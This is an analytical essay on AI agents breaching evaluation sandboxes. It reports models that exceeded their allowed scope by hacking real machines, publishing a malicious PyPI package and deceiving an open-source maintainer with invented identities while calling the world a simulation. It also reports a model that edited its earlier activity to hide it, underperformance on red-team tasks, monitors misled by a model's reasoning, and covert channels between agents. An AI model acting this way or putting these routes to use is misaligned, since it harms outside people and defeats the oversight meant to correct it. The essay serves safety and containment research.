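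The last incident Anthropic found was the earliest. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognized that it could no longer solve the task and tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's evaluation software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it found an outsider's machine, mistook it for part of the exercise, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it ran out of tokens.

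Both models were mistaken about what they were permitted to do. Neither reasoned that the internet was fake, so a more obviously real target might not have corrected the mistake.

### Two models that took the internet for a simulation

The third case involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5. Its target machine was set to run for only 24 hours, and it shut down during the task. While searching for it, the model reached the public internet and used about 50,000 tokens testing whether what it saw was real. Some replies seemed to arrive too quickly for a real network. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet and that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants. It attacked several of these machines and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

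Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. Its task was to hack a fictional company. Within about 30 actions, it had found login details that gave it access to the real internet. It also found instructions for the company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. The model decided to publish malicious code under that package's name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the fictional staff to install it.

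Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account to publish anything, and the account required an email address. Most email services required a phone number. The model spent most of the run on this problem, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. It then found an email provider that PyPI accepted and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One system exposed its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

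Early in the run, Mythos 5 had considered that the registry might be real, and wrote that publishing there would then be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It dismissed this possibility partly because the systems gave the date as 2026, which was correct but which the model took as a sign that somebody had staged them. When the security scanners installed its package, the model assumed they were scripted actors.

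Evaluators usually worry that an agent will recognise a simulation and behave better than it otherwise would. In these two cases, agents instead mistook the real world for a simulation and harmed people outside the evaluation. Making simulations more realistic may reduce the first problem but make the second more likely. An agent that knows good simulations look real can infer little from a realistic target about whether it is in a simulation. Anthropic made a similar point in defence of its models in July.

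### How far the models believed it

At that time, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which seemed to have acted on a false belief that Anthropic's prompts had encouraged. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It described their reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and their behaviour as reckless.

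Part of the evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Some of this gap has an innocent explanation, because the copies had not read a prompt saying that everything was simulated.

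The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, that share was close to zero, even though evidence that the internet was real had been growing.

A stronger test was to edit what the model had just seen and rerun it from that point. When signs of a real network were added just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11% without them. It went ahead with the attack in about 45% of reruns either way, which is hard to explain if the attack seemed acceptable to it because it believed the target was not real.

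This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text picked up hints of doubt that were absent from the model's written reasoning, but these tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

The research model did better in some respects, admitting at least some bias every time the researchers asked about it. But its decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, was mostly luck. When the researchers reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop.

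Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's examination of its own models. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript so others can check its interpretation, and it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents.

### What made the models stop

The same reruns also tested what could have prevented the attacks.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
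|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never published by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Research model | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | Always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone |
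| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted against the real site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | Acted in 23%, nearly always only to read pages or data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted |

Plainly stating what the model was allowed to do worked much better than hinting that a system was real, which had little effect. The effect of a reminder faded within a few turns, so a single line at the start of a 30-hour run may not be enough. The figures are rough because the reruns began from transcripts in which the model was often already misbehaving, and in the longer reruns another Claude model simulated the responses from the outside world.

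The research model's result supports letting agents report a broken task, and the early Opus 4.6 shows that the exit has to work.

### Internet access by design

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Between July 25 and 28, it compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs with seven models. The agents ran inside virtual machines and none tried to break out, so making the virtual machines harder to escape would have made no difference.

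AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 17 came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The remaining five models had no recorded incidents in 44 combined runs. The actions were not independent, since most belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

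In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful programs. The Record points out that this agent relied mainly on social tactics, whereas the agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents had attacked machines.

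GPT-5.6 Sol did less. According to OpenAI, it reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public, and it placed attack code for the range on a server reachable from the public internet. There is no evidence that any outside system contacted that server.

The prompt specified which networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. But it gave no rules for using the internet, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with safety training. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its limits. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

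AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on July 28, when it flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff contained the incident within about an hour. The institute had no system for watching the evaluation itself as it ran. The transcript of the agent's reasoning was also incomplete. The Record reports that a smaller Anthropic model, which summarises Mythos 5's reasoning, at one point appeared to refuse to continue because the plans involved social engineering and account compromise. Safety training in a monitoring tool can therefore leave gaps in the transcript where the agent's behaviour is worst.

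### Explaining the behaviour

AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of this incident on October 23. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the original evaluation. As in the real incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently.

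Anthropic had already built an imitation for its September report, based on its own incidents and AISI's. The agent had to capture a flag that it could reach only by going outside its limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving somebody, in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning described at least part of the situation as fake.

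Here the model correctly identified the characters it attacked as fictional, which makes the figures difficult to interpret because it might not attack real people. Anthropic is cautious about the rates for this reason, and because the AI system running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. The live incidents support this recommendation, because Mythos 5 used the same kind of reasoning when its targets were real. A harmful action in a simulation therefore deserves more weight in a propensity evaluation, though how often it occurs there may not reliably predict how often it occurs elsewhere.

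Good behaviour in an evaluation is still hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training has improved or because they realise they are being evaluated.

Anthropic found some support for the training explanation. Models learn many tasks on imitation websites and applications, which may incline them to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because this was "a sandbox anyway". Many of these cases came from broken tasks with no proper solution. The behavior became less common as training went on, so the training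 does not seem to have rewarded it consistently.

Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on early exercises that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. It released a version trained without them, partly because it suspected that the exercises made the model lazy and partly because its employees found the released version more usable. It now calls omitting the exercises a mistake. Researchers later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on more exercises of this kind. It averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model. The scores come from an AI grader and only 12 scenarios, but they suggest that training can reduce the problem. Anthropic did not find a single root cause of the problem.

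### Finding incidents afterwards

The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them without the review of old transcripts.

That review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents within a day but missed the fourth. To save time, the company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while collecting material for METR, about seven months after the incident with the early version of Opus 4.6.

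Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding the known cases is a useful check, but it does not show how many unknown cases a scan would miss. A transcript without visible signs of internet access would not have reached the second stage. The reviewer can also make mistakes, as another monitor did when Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 transcript. That monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify the actions as permitted. When the researchers removed the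 reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The opposite was true for the research model. The monitor caught that incident only because the agent had written in its reasoning that it was causing harm. An evaluator might therefore do best to review each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without it.

### New rules for testing

Anthropic had monitored its evaluations less closely than its internal coding agents, and outside evaluations least. It generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. In August it introduced a classifier that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If the classifier flags a command, it stops the command from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the three incidents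 it studied in depth, though new attacks are harder to catch than known ones.

Anthropic also set rules for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model look for ways out under close supervision, preferably with a second sandbox around the first. They should also confirm that the task is solvable in principle and monitor the run in real time.

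Prompts have to state which targets and actions are in scope, and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the sandbox leaks, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat anything it reaches as fake. The instruction does little harm in a capability evaluation, but a propensity evaluation that includes it measures whether the agent obeys an explicit rule, not what it would do without one.

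Hacking tests were not the only source of trouble. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
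- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company described the effects as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less severe than in the four earlier incidents. But filling in a form and fetching a web page are ordinary tasks for an agent, and an evaluator would be less likely to plan for an attack during such tasks than during a hacking test.

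Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests, and is building finer network controls to keep some realism.

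## OpenAI's offline environment and the limits of isolation

Anthropic and AISI responded to their incidents by restricting live internet access in evaluations. OpenAI also removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, 2026, describes the environment where the company now trains and tests these models, and how it used its own models to attack that environment and find weaknesses. Some of the models in this environment have not finished their safety training, so OpenAI cannot rely on them to behave well if a barrier fails.

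### The September connection

OpenAI had already tightened its isolation once, after the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet, then let work resume case by case. The most important new rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was that an agent should not be able to reach the internet by taking over a single sandbox or supporting service. OpenAI also removed shared services that agents might exploit, cut back permanent permissions, and required stronger sandboxes for programs written by a model.

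OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and refer anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the run as a whole. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

These changes did not prevent the next incident. *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that on September 20 an internal research model was working on a puzzle that involved identifying a person from details of their life and clues from a blog. The model's search tool found no match and other search engines didn't help, so it looked for other ways to connect. Because of a misconfiguration, the service that looks up website addresses could still contact outside servers, and the model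 used it to question a public chatbot. It asked for the capital of France, received the answer "Paris", and then sent the chatbot its clues, but it never identified the person.

Nobody had asked the model to test the network, and the puzzle was unrelated to hacking. The access was narrow, but a model that can only exchange messages with a chatbot can still send information out and get advice back.

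OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the automatic system for ending suspicious runs did not work. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the model first connected. Forkast adds that the monitoring had missed the model's other attempts by the same route. Forkast uses AI writers, so its details need some caution, although it quotes OpenAI directly on the delayed shutdown. Staff took this alarm seriously, unlike the warning in June, when they had let the run continue, but they had no quick way to act on it.

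OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, to investigate the weakness and strengthen the isolation. Forkast reports that engineers added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have kept the model off the internet. OpenAI also planned new training runs to remove the model's tendency to misbehave. It had reason to worry, because the research model behind most of the July attack had learned to use improvised channels during training.

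### The stored web and the layers around it

In the new environment, models browse and search real web pages that OpenAI has saved and indexed in advance, without a live connection. They can still run code, use a browser and operate a computer, within limits that depend on the task. Agents allowed to work together can share specified resources, and OpenAI keeps everything else separate.

The stored web removes much of the need for a connection, but other layers have to stop a model that tries to connect anyway. If a model writes a malicious program, the program runs in a container with access only to the files and processes its task requires. If it breaks out of the container, it is still inside a small virtual machine with its own kernel. If it also gets past the hypervisor, it controls the physical server, but firewalls still limit which connections the server can make, and a separate system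 of identities and permissions limits which cloud services it can use. Monitoring covers the whole run, so staff may be able to notice and stop an attack even after a barrier has failed.

According to The Stack, a technology news site, OpenAI uses small virtual machines instead of relying on gVisor, the imitation kernel, because an attacker might take over gVisor and then the host's kernel, whereas the processor itself helps keep a virtual machine separate from the host.

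Several layers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each of two layers, and the layers fail independently, it gets past both about once in 10,000 attempts. If both layers depend on the same password or setting, one mistake opens both, and the chance stays near 1%. OpenAI listed having independent controls among the lessons of the July attack, in which much had depended on one package service.

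According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now ends a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, after which the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. On November 9, OpenAI had announced Control Room, which it calls a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

Those 35 seconds start at the order to halt, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem. In September, detection and the start of human review took up to 18 minutes. A working halt control would have shortened the incident considerably, but the model would still have had time to send its clues. Nobody gives the order if the monitoring misses an attempt altogether, as it apparently did with some of the earlier ones.

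One user on the forum Hacker News asked why OpenAI didn't just unplug the network cable. OpenAI says the facility still needs some outside connections to collect performance figures, record logs and check identities. This creates a conflict between isolation and monitoring, because a connection that carries logs out may also give an agent a way out. OpenAI had already called "airgap", the usual word for complete disconnection, underspecified in an older post on protecting its models from theft. Kreibich and colleagues had faced a similar choice over which connections to keep in GQ, their malware farm.

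### OpenAI's models attack the environment

OpenAI tested its barriers by telling teams of its strongest models to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries, or pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026), the models included a GPT-6 Astra Cyber model that OpenAI had not yet released, and the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. A hundred billion tokens is enough for a thousand of the longest attempts in SandboxEscapeBench.

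The researchers gave some agents source code, configuration details and documents about known flaws. They also built a copy of the system in which the agent began with full control of the host machine, as if it had already broken out of its sandbox and evaded the monitoring. Starting there is sensible because agents that had to escape the virtual machine first would reach the outer barriers only when the inner ones failed, and a strong virtual machine could hide a weak firewall.

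In several experiments, agents combined software flaws to escape the small virtual machines and run commands on the host. SandboxEscapeBench had relied on this kind of barrier to contain its agents.

Agents also found limited routes to the internet. OpenAI had kept only a few services with outside connections, and the agents found flaws in almost every one. In one of the tests that began with control of the host, an agent used a connection that the firewall allowed and got the service at the other end to contact an outside address. OpenAI had removed Artifactory after agents misused it in a similar way, but each remaining service had the same potential weakness.

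Agents in separate virtual machines passed test secrets to each other without a network connection or a file that both could write to. The machines shared a physical server, so one agent's activity slightly affected timing that the other could measure. Lampson described this general kind of covert channel in 1973. Most of the channels that OpenAI's agents found were slow and hard to use, and in most of these tests the researchers had given hints about the direction of the message or how to encode it.

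A slow channel could carry a password or a short description of a flaw, but it could not have carried the more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged in July. Whether an evaluator can accept a small leak, as Lampson thought some customers might, depends on what information the agents have to share with each other.

OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened the network limits and began monitoring the covert channels. It also sent fixes to the Linux kernel and to the open-source projects gVisor, Docker's Moby and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. Other evaluators benefit too, because many of their sandboxes run on the same software.

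Another Hacker News user complained that OpenAI had given its agents all the tools and was now pretending to be surprised. Someone else replied that a test of a defence should favour the attacker, which seems right, particularly since the agents in July had days to study the systems around them. The results show that the barriers had holes. But because the agents had help, the results are weak evidence of how often an agent with an ordinary task would look for one.

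### Why a search cannot prove that no flaws remain

According to Constantin, OpenAI said that its agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, and that it expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about. The first statement still allows for difficult escapes, and for easy ones that the monitors would catch.

Each flaw that agents find and engineers repair makes the environment safer. No number of such discoveries shows that the agents have found the last one, and a search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than one might hope. Suppose that after all the repairs, *n* agents search independently and none gets out. If each had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of this result would be

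(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing no successes in *n* searches is below 5% when the success rate *p* is more than about 3/*n*. Finding none in 3,000 searches would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 0.1% per agent. Even at that rate, if 1,200 agents tried to escape, about as many as used the main message board in July, there would be a 70% chance that at least one got out.

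Real searches fall short of these conditions. Agents running the same model have similar blind spots, so a search by a thousand of them is less thorough than one by a thousand independent searchers. Engineers also keep changing the system, and each change can introduce a new mistake. Most importantly, the calculation covers only agents as capable as the ones that searched, but OpenAI built the environment to hold their successors.

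The agents searching for ways out may also be holding back. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that the model had underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI therefore can't conclude that an environment is secure because a model found no flaws, just as an evaluator can't conclude that a model lacks a capability because it failed an evaluation, though the report doesn't show that Astra Cyber held back in this search. OpenAI could partly check for this by planting some flaws and counting how many the agents report, although planted flaws might be easier to find than real ones.

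Whiteley (2026) says in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is that people cannot tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Red-teaming can help, although it cannot prove that a sandbox is completely secure. If the same agents, with the same budget and documents, escape from one design in an hour but fail to escape from another in a month, an evaluator has good reason to prefer the second.

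### What the stored web cannot imitate

An agent can read the real text of a stored forum page, but it cannot post a question and get an answer from a stranger. It also cannot open an account, buy something or see how a page changes during the day. Any page that OpenAI didn't save is missing.

Huxiu compares the stored web with WebArena, an independent research project that provides a few working websites for agents to use, including a shop, a forum and a platform for software developers. An agent in WebArena can create a code repository, and the scoring program checks whether the repository exists. WebArena lets agents do far more than the stored web does, but gives them far less to read. A test that needs both would have to add working services to the stored pages, and each service could contain flaws for an agent to exploit.

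How much information a test loses offline depends on what it measures. A good stored copy may be all an agent needs to answer a question from published articles. A test of hacking ability loses more, which is why AISI had allowed internet access. Tests of how agents treat people may lose the most. The agent that invented identities to pressure an open-source maintainer could have found the maintainer's name in a stored copy, but the maintainer could not have replied. The copy would have protected the maintainer, but AISI might not have seen the deception.

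An agent may also recognise that it is using a stored copy of the web. A single missing page is weak evidence, since the real web is full of dead links. The absence of any page newer than a certain date, together with forms that never work, is much stronger evidence. Malware analysts had the same problem when malware recognised their computers by the lack of any signs of use. An agent that only has to read may never come across signs that the web is stored, so a stored copy is probably more convincing for research tasks than for tasks that require the agent to act.

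More immediately, an agent that can't find content it needs may look for another way to get it, as happened in May and again in September. A stored copy of the web could produce more such cases, since it lacks most of what is online. Evaluators can reduce the risk by checking that the copy contains what the task requires and by letting the agent report missing content.

Anthropic suspects that practice on imitation websites inclines models to assume they are in a simulation. If so, a model that has seen only copies of the web during training might carry that assumption into ordinary use. OpenAI's stored pages come from real sites, which may help, but the model still learns that its actions there affect nobody.

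OpenAI says its offline rule is a response to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and will stay until better safeguards exist.

### Can sandboxing be enough?

While OpenAI's training was paused, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote about a dispute that had been growing since July. Some people blamed the escapes on poor security engineering, while others thought that capable enough agents would get out of any sandbox. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

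Much of Green's account of the July incident supports the first group. Staff had not acted on early warnings, and when they rebuilt the package service they left unfixed a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. None of this required an unusually capable model, and a well-run security team could have prevented much of it. The September incident also supports this group, since it involved a misconfigured service and a shutdown system that failed when OpenAI needed it.

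The best evidence for the other side comes from a small experiment. Artem Dinaburg, who led the work on Ether in 2008, now works at the security company Trail of Bits. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from the kind of virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox. It escaped three times:

| State of the computer | Flaws the model used |
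|---|---|
| Before he installed the latest updates | Recently published flaws in the host's kernel |
| Fully updated | Published flaws whose fixes had not reached the updates, or that nobody had classed as security problems |
| Virtual-machine software rebuilt from the newest source code | Several flaws that were previously unknown |

Ordinary maintenance would have stopped only the first escape. The model worked for hours with little help, and Dinaburg's main job was to restart the computer when an attempt froze it. He concluded that people can no longer assume a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* supports his view of what the newest models can do. It reports that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

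The security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed the result in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), introducing it with the words "It won't work". Commenters on his site objected that Dinaburg had chosen the wrong tools, and one would have first asked why the computer had an internet connection at all. The objection about tools has merit, because a general-purpose virtual machine includes many features that a sandbox does not need, and each one may contain flaws. But a smaller virtual machine is not a complete answer, because OpenAI's agents escaped from stripped-down ones as well. It may still be much harder to escape, since the agents had a great deal of help in some tests.

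A better reply to Dinaburg is that an escape takes time and often produces detectable signs. A model that spends hours on an attack and repeatedly freezes its host gives a monitoring system many chances to detect it. On this view, a barrier only has to delay the agent long enough for somebody to stop the run. OpenAI's combination of several layers, constant monitoring and a quick halt relies on that delay. It works less well when an agent already knows of a flaw, perhaps from another agent, and it fails if the monitoring doesn't recognise the attack.

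The two groups' views are compatible. Better engineering would probably have prevented both incidents, but OpenAI's agents still found holes after months of engineering work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI doesn't rely on isolation alone either. In August it described three safeguards: security measures, monitoring and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, for instance, introduces a hacking model that the company trained to stay within the limits researchers set.

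Isolation is also a less complete solution for agents in ordinary use, which would be much less useful without email, Slack or shared documents. Willison quotes Green's argument that these services could carry instructions from one personal agent to another, as the package service did for the July agents. That would make a worm (a program that spreads from one computer to the next) possible.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) separates what an agent can reach from what it may do there. In its example, an agent is allowed to use a booking service, with no limit on whose reservations it can change. A sandbox can block the service, but protecting other customers while the agent uses it requires limiting the agent's authority. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) similarly divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Anthropic says safeguards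 and training have reduced the likelihood, but it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, access it would have refused a year earlier. If the chance of failure halves while the possible damage triples, the expected damage rises by half.

### Containment as evidence in a safety case

OpenAI has begun to use evidence about containment to decide whether training may continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28 during the pause, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north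 star" and accepts that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as the ones in those industries, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, makes containment the main safeguard while a model is still in research. Once staff begin to use the model, OpenAI puts more emphasis on alignment tests and close monitoring, and after public release it adds protection against misuse. This order makes sense because a model early in training may not yet have learned to respect limits, so the argument for continuing the run has to rest largely on what the model is unable to do.

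The red-teaming could support several separate claims in such an argument. Failed escape attempts are evidence that an agent would have difficulty getting out of its virtual machine. The tests that began with control of the host are evidence about whether the network limits would hold if an agent did get out. Timed drills could show how quickly staff can stop a run. It is useful to keep these claims separate because an incident may refute one without refuting the others. The September connection, for example, disproved the claims about network limits and automatic shutdown but did not involve an escape from a virtual machine. OpenAI's guidelines also cover the investigation of such incidents.

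All this evidence goes out of date as models improve. Before a training run, OpenAI can test the environment only with existing models, which the run is meant to surpass. Continuous testing reduces this problem because a model can attack the barriers during its own training. In August, OpenAI also began to require its strictest isolation for any work involving Astra or its hacking models, and a significant number of jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to the new environment.

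## How models tell a test from real use

An agent that cannot escape its sandbox may still recognise it. Malware detects a sandbox mainly by examining the computer. A language model can do the same, and it can also recognise a test from the task, because its training data contains a lot of writing about AI evaluations and sometimes the benchmarks themselves.

### Asking models to sort transcripts

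In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models tell a test from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and the rest from real use, and asked nine of the strongest models of the time which were which. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and builds on it. A model reads a finished transcript, then answers a question about where it came from. The question may be whether the conversation was an evaluation, who benefits from the answer, or whether the exchange seems to have arisen naturally.

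In Li and colleagues' version, the model answers up to five such questions, and the transcript's score is the share of answers in which the model calls it a test. The usual measure of how well a model sorts transcripts is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

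Suppose a model gives three tests scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real conversations scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The test has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a test and a real conversation. The exception is the test at 0.4 paired with the conversation at 0.6. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

The best model in the 2025 study distinguished tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83, which was below a simple human baseline according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026). On transcripts of agents using tools, the best result was 0.95. These transcripts may offer more clues because they usually include files, commands and error messages as well as conversation. The models tested are now well out of date.

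A model can have a high AUC and still mislabel many conversations, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks them. It could label almost every conversation a test and still score well if it gave the actual tests slightly higher probabilities. When Li and colleagues had six models judge transcripts of real coding sessions, about half of the answers wrongly labeled them tests. Mythos 5 also mistook the real internet for a simulation.

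### How much depends on the method

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 scores because the transcripts were different.

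Some of the score may come from differences between the transcripts that have little to do with testing. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest were agent sessions. A judge that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would have an AUC of about 0.60 from format alone. All 12 models scored much higher, but other such differences could be harder to spot.

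A model's score also depends on the choice of questions. Needham and colleagues picked five that worked well at low cost with GPT-4.1, then used them for every model. Li and colleagues chose the best set for each model from a list of 20, and found that using a fixed set could lower a model's AUC by up to 0.08. Their best and worst models differed by only 0.13, so a ranking based on one set of questions may partly reflect which models those questions suited.

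When GPT-5.4 judged whether transcripts from two benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of professional work, were tests, its answers nearly reversed depending on the question. It called almost none of them tests when asked about the motive for the task, but at least 89% of them tests when asked where the transcripts came from. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can use a task that somebody really needed done.

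Li and colleagues also found that judgements depended on which model had written the real transcripts. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as most like real use. Across the six models in this experiment, which model wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, mostly because the models' styles differed. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with ones written by the judge didn't remove the effect. An evaluator who compares tests run on one model with real conversations from another may therefore measure how well a judge tells the two models apart.

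Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on what models notice for themselves, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which neither study tested. A model judging a transcript also sees the whole run, while an agent partway through a run sees only what has happened so far but can investigate further.

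Counting how often models mention a test in their reasoning gives a lower limit on how often they notice one. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research found such remarks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but that rate is weak evidence of whether they noticed.

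### Signals inside the model

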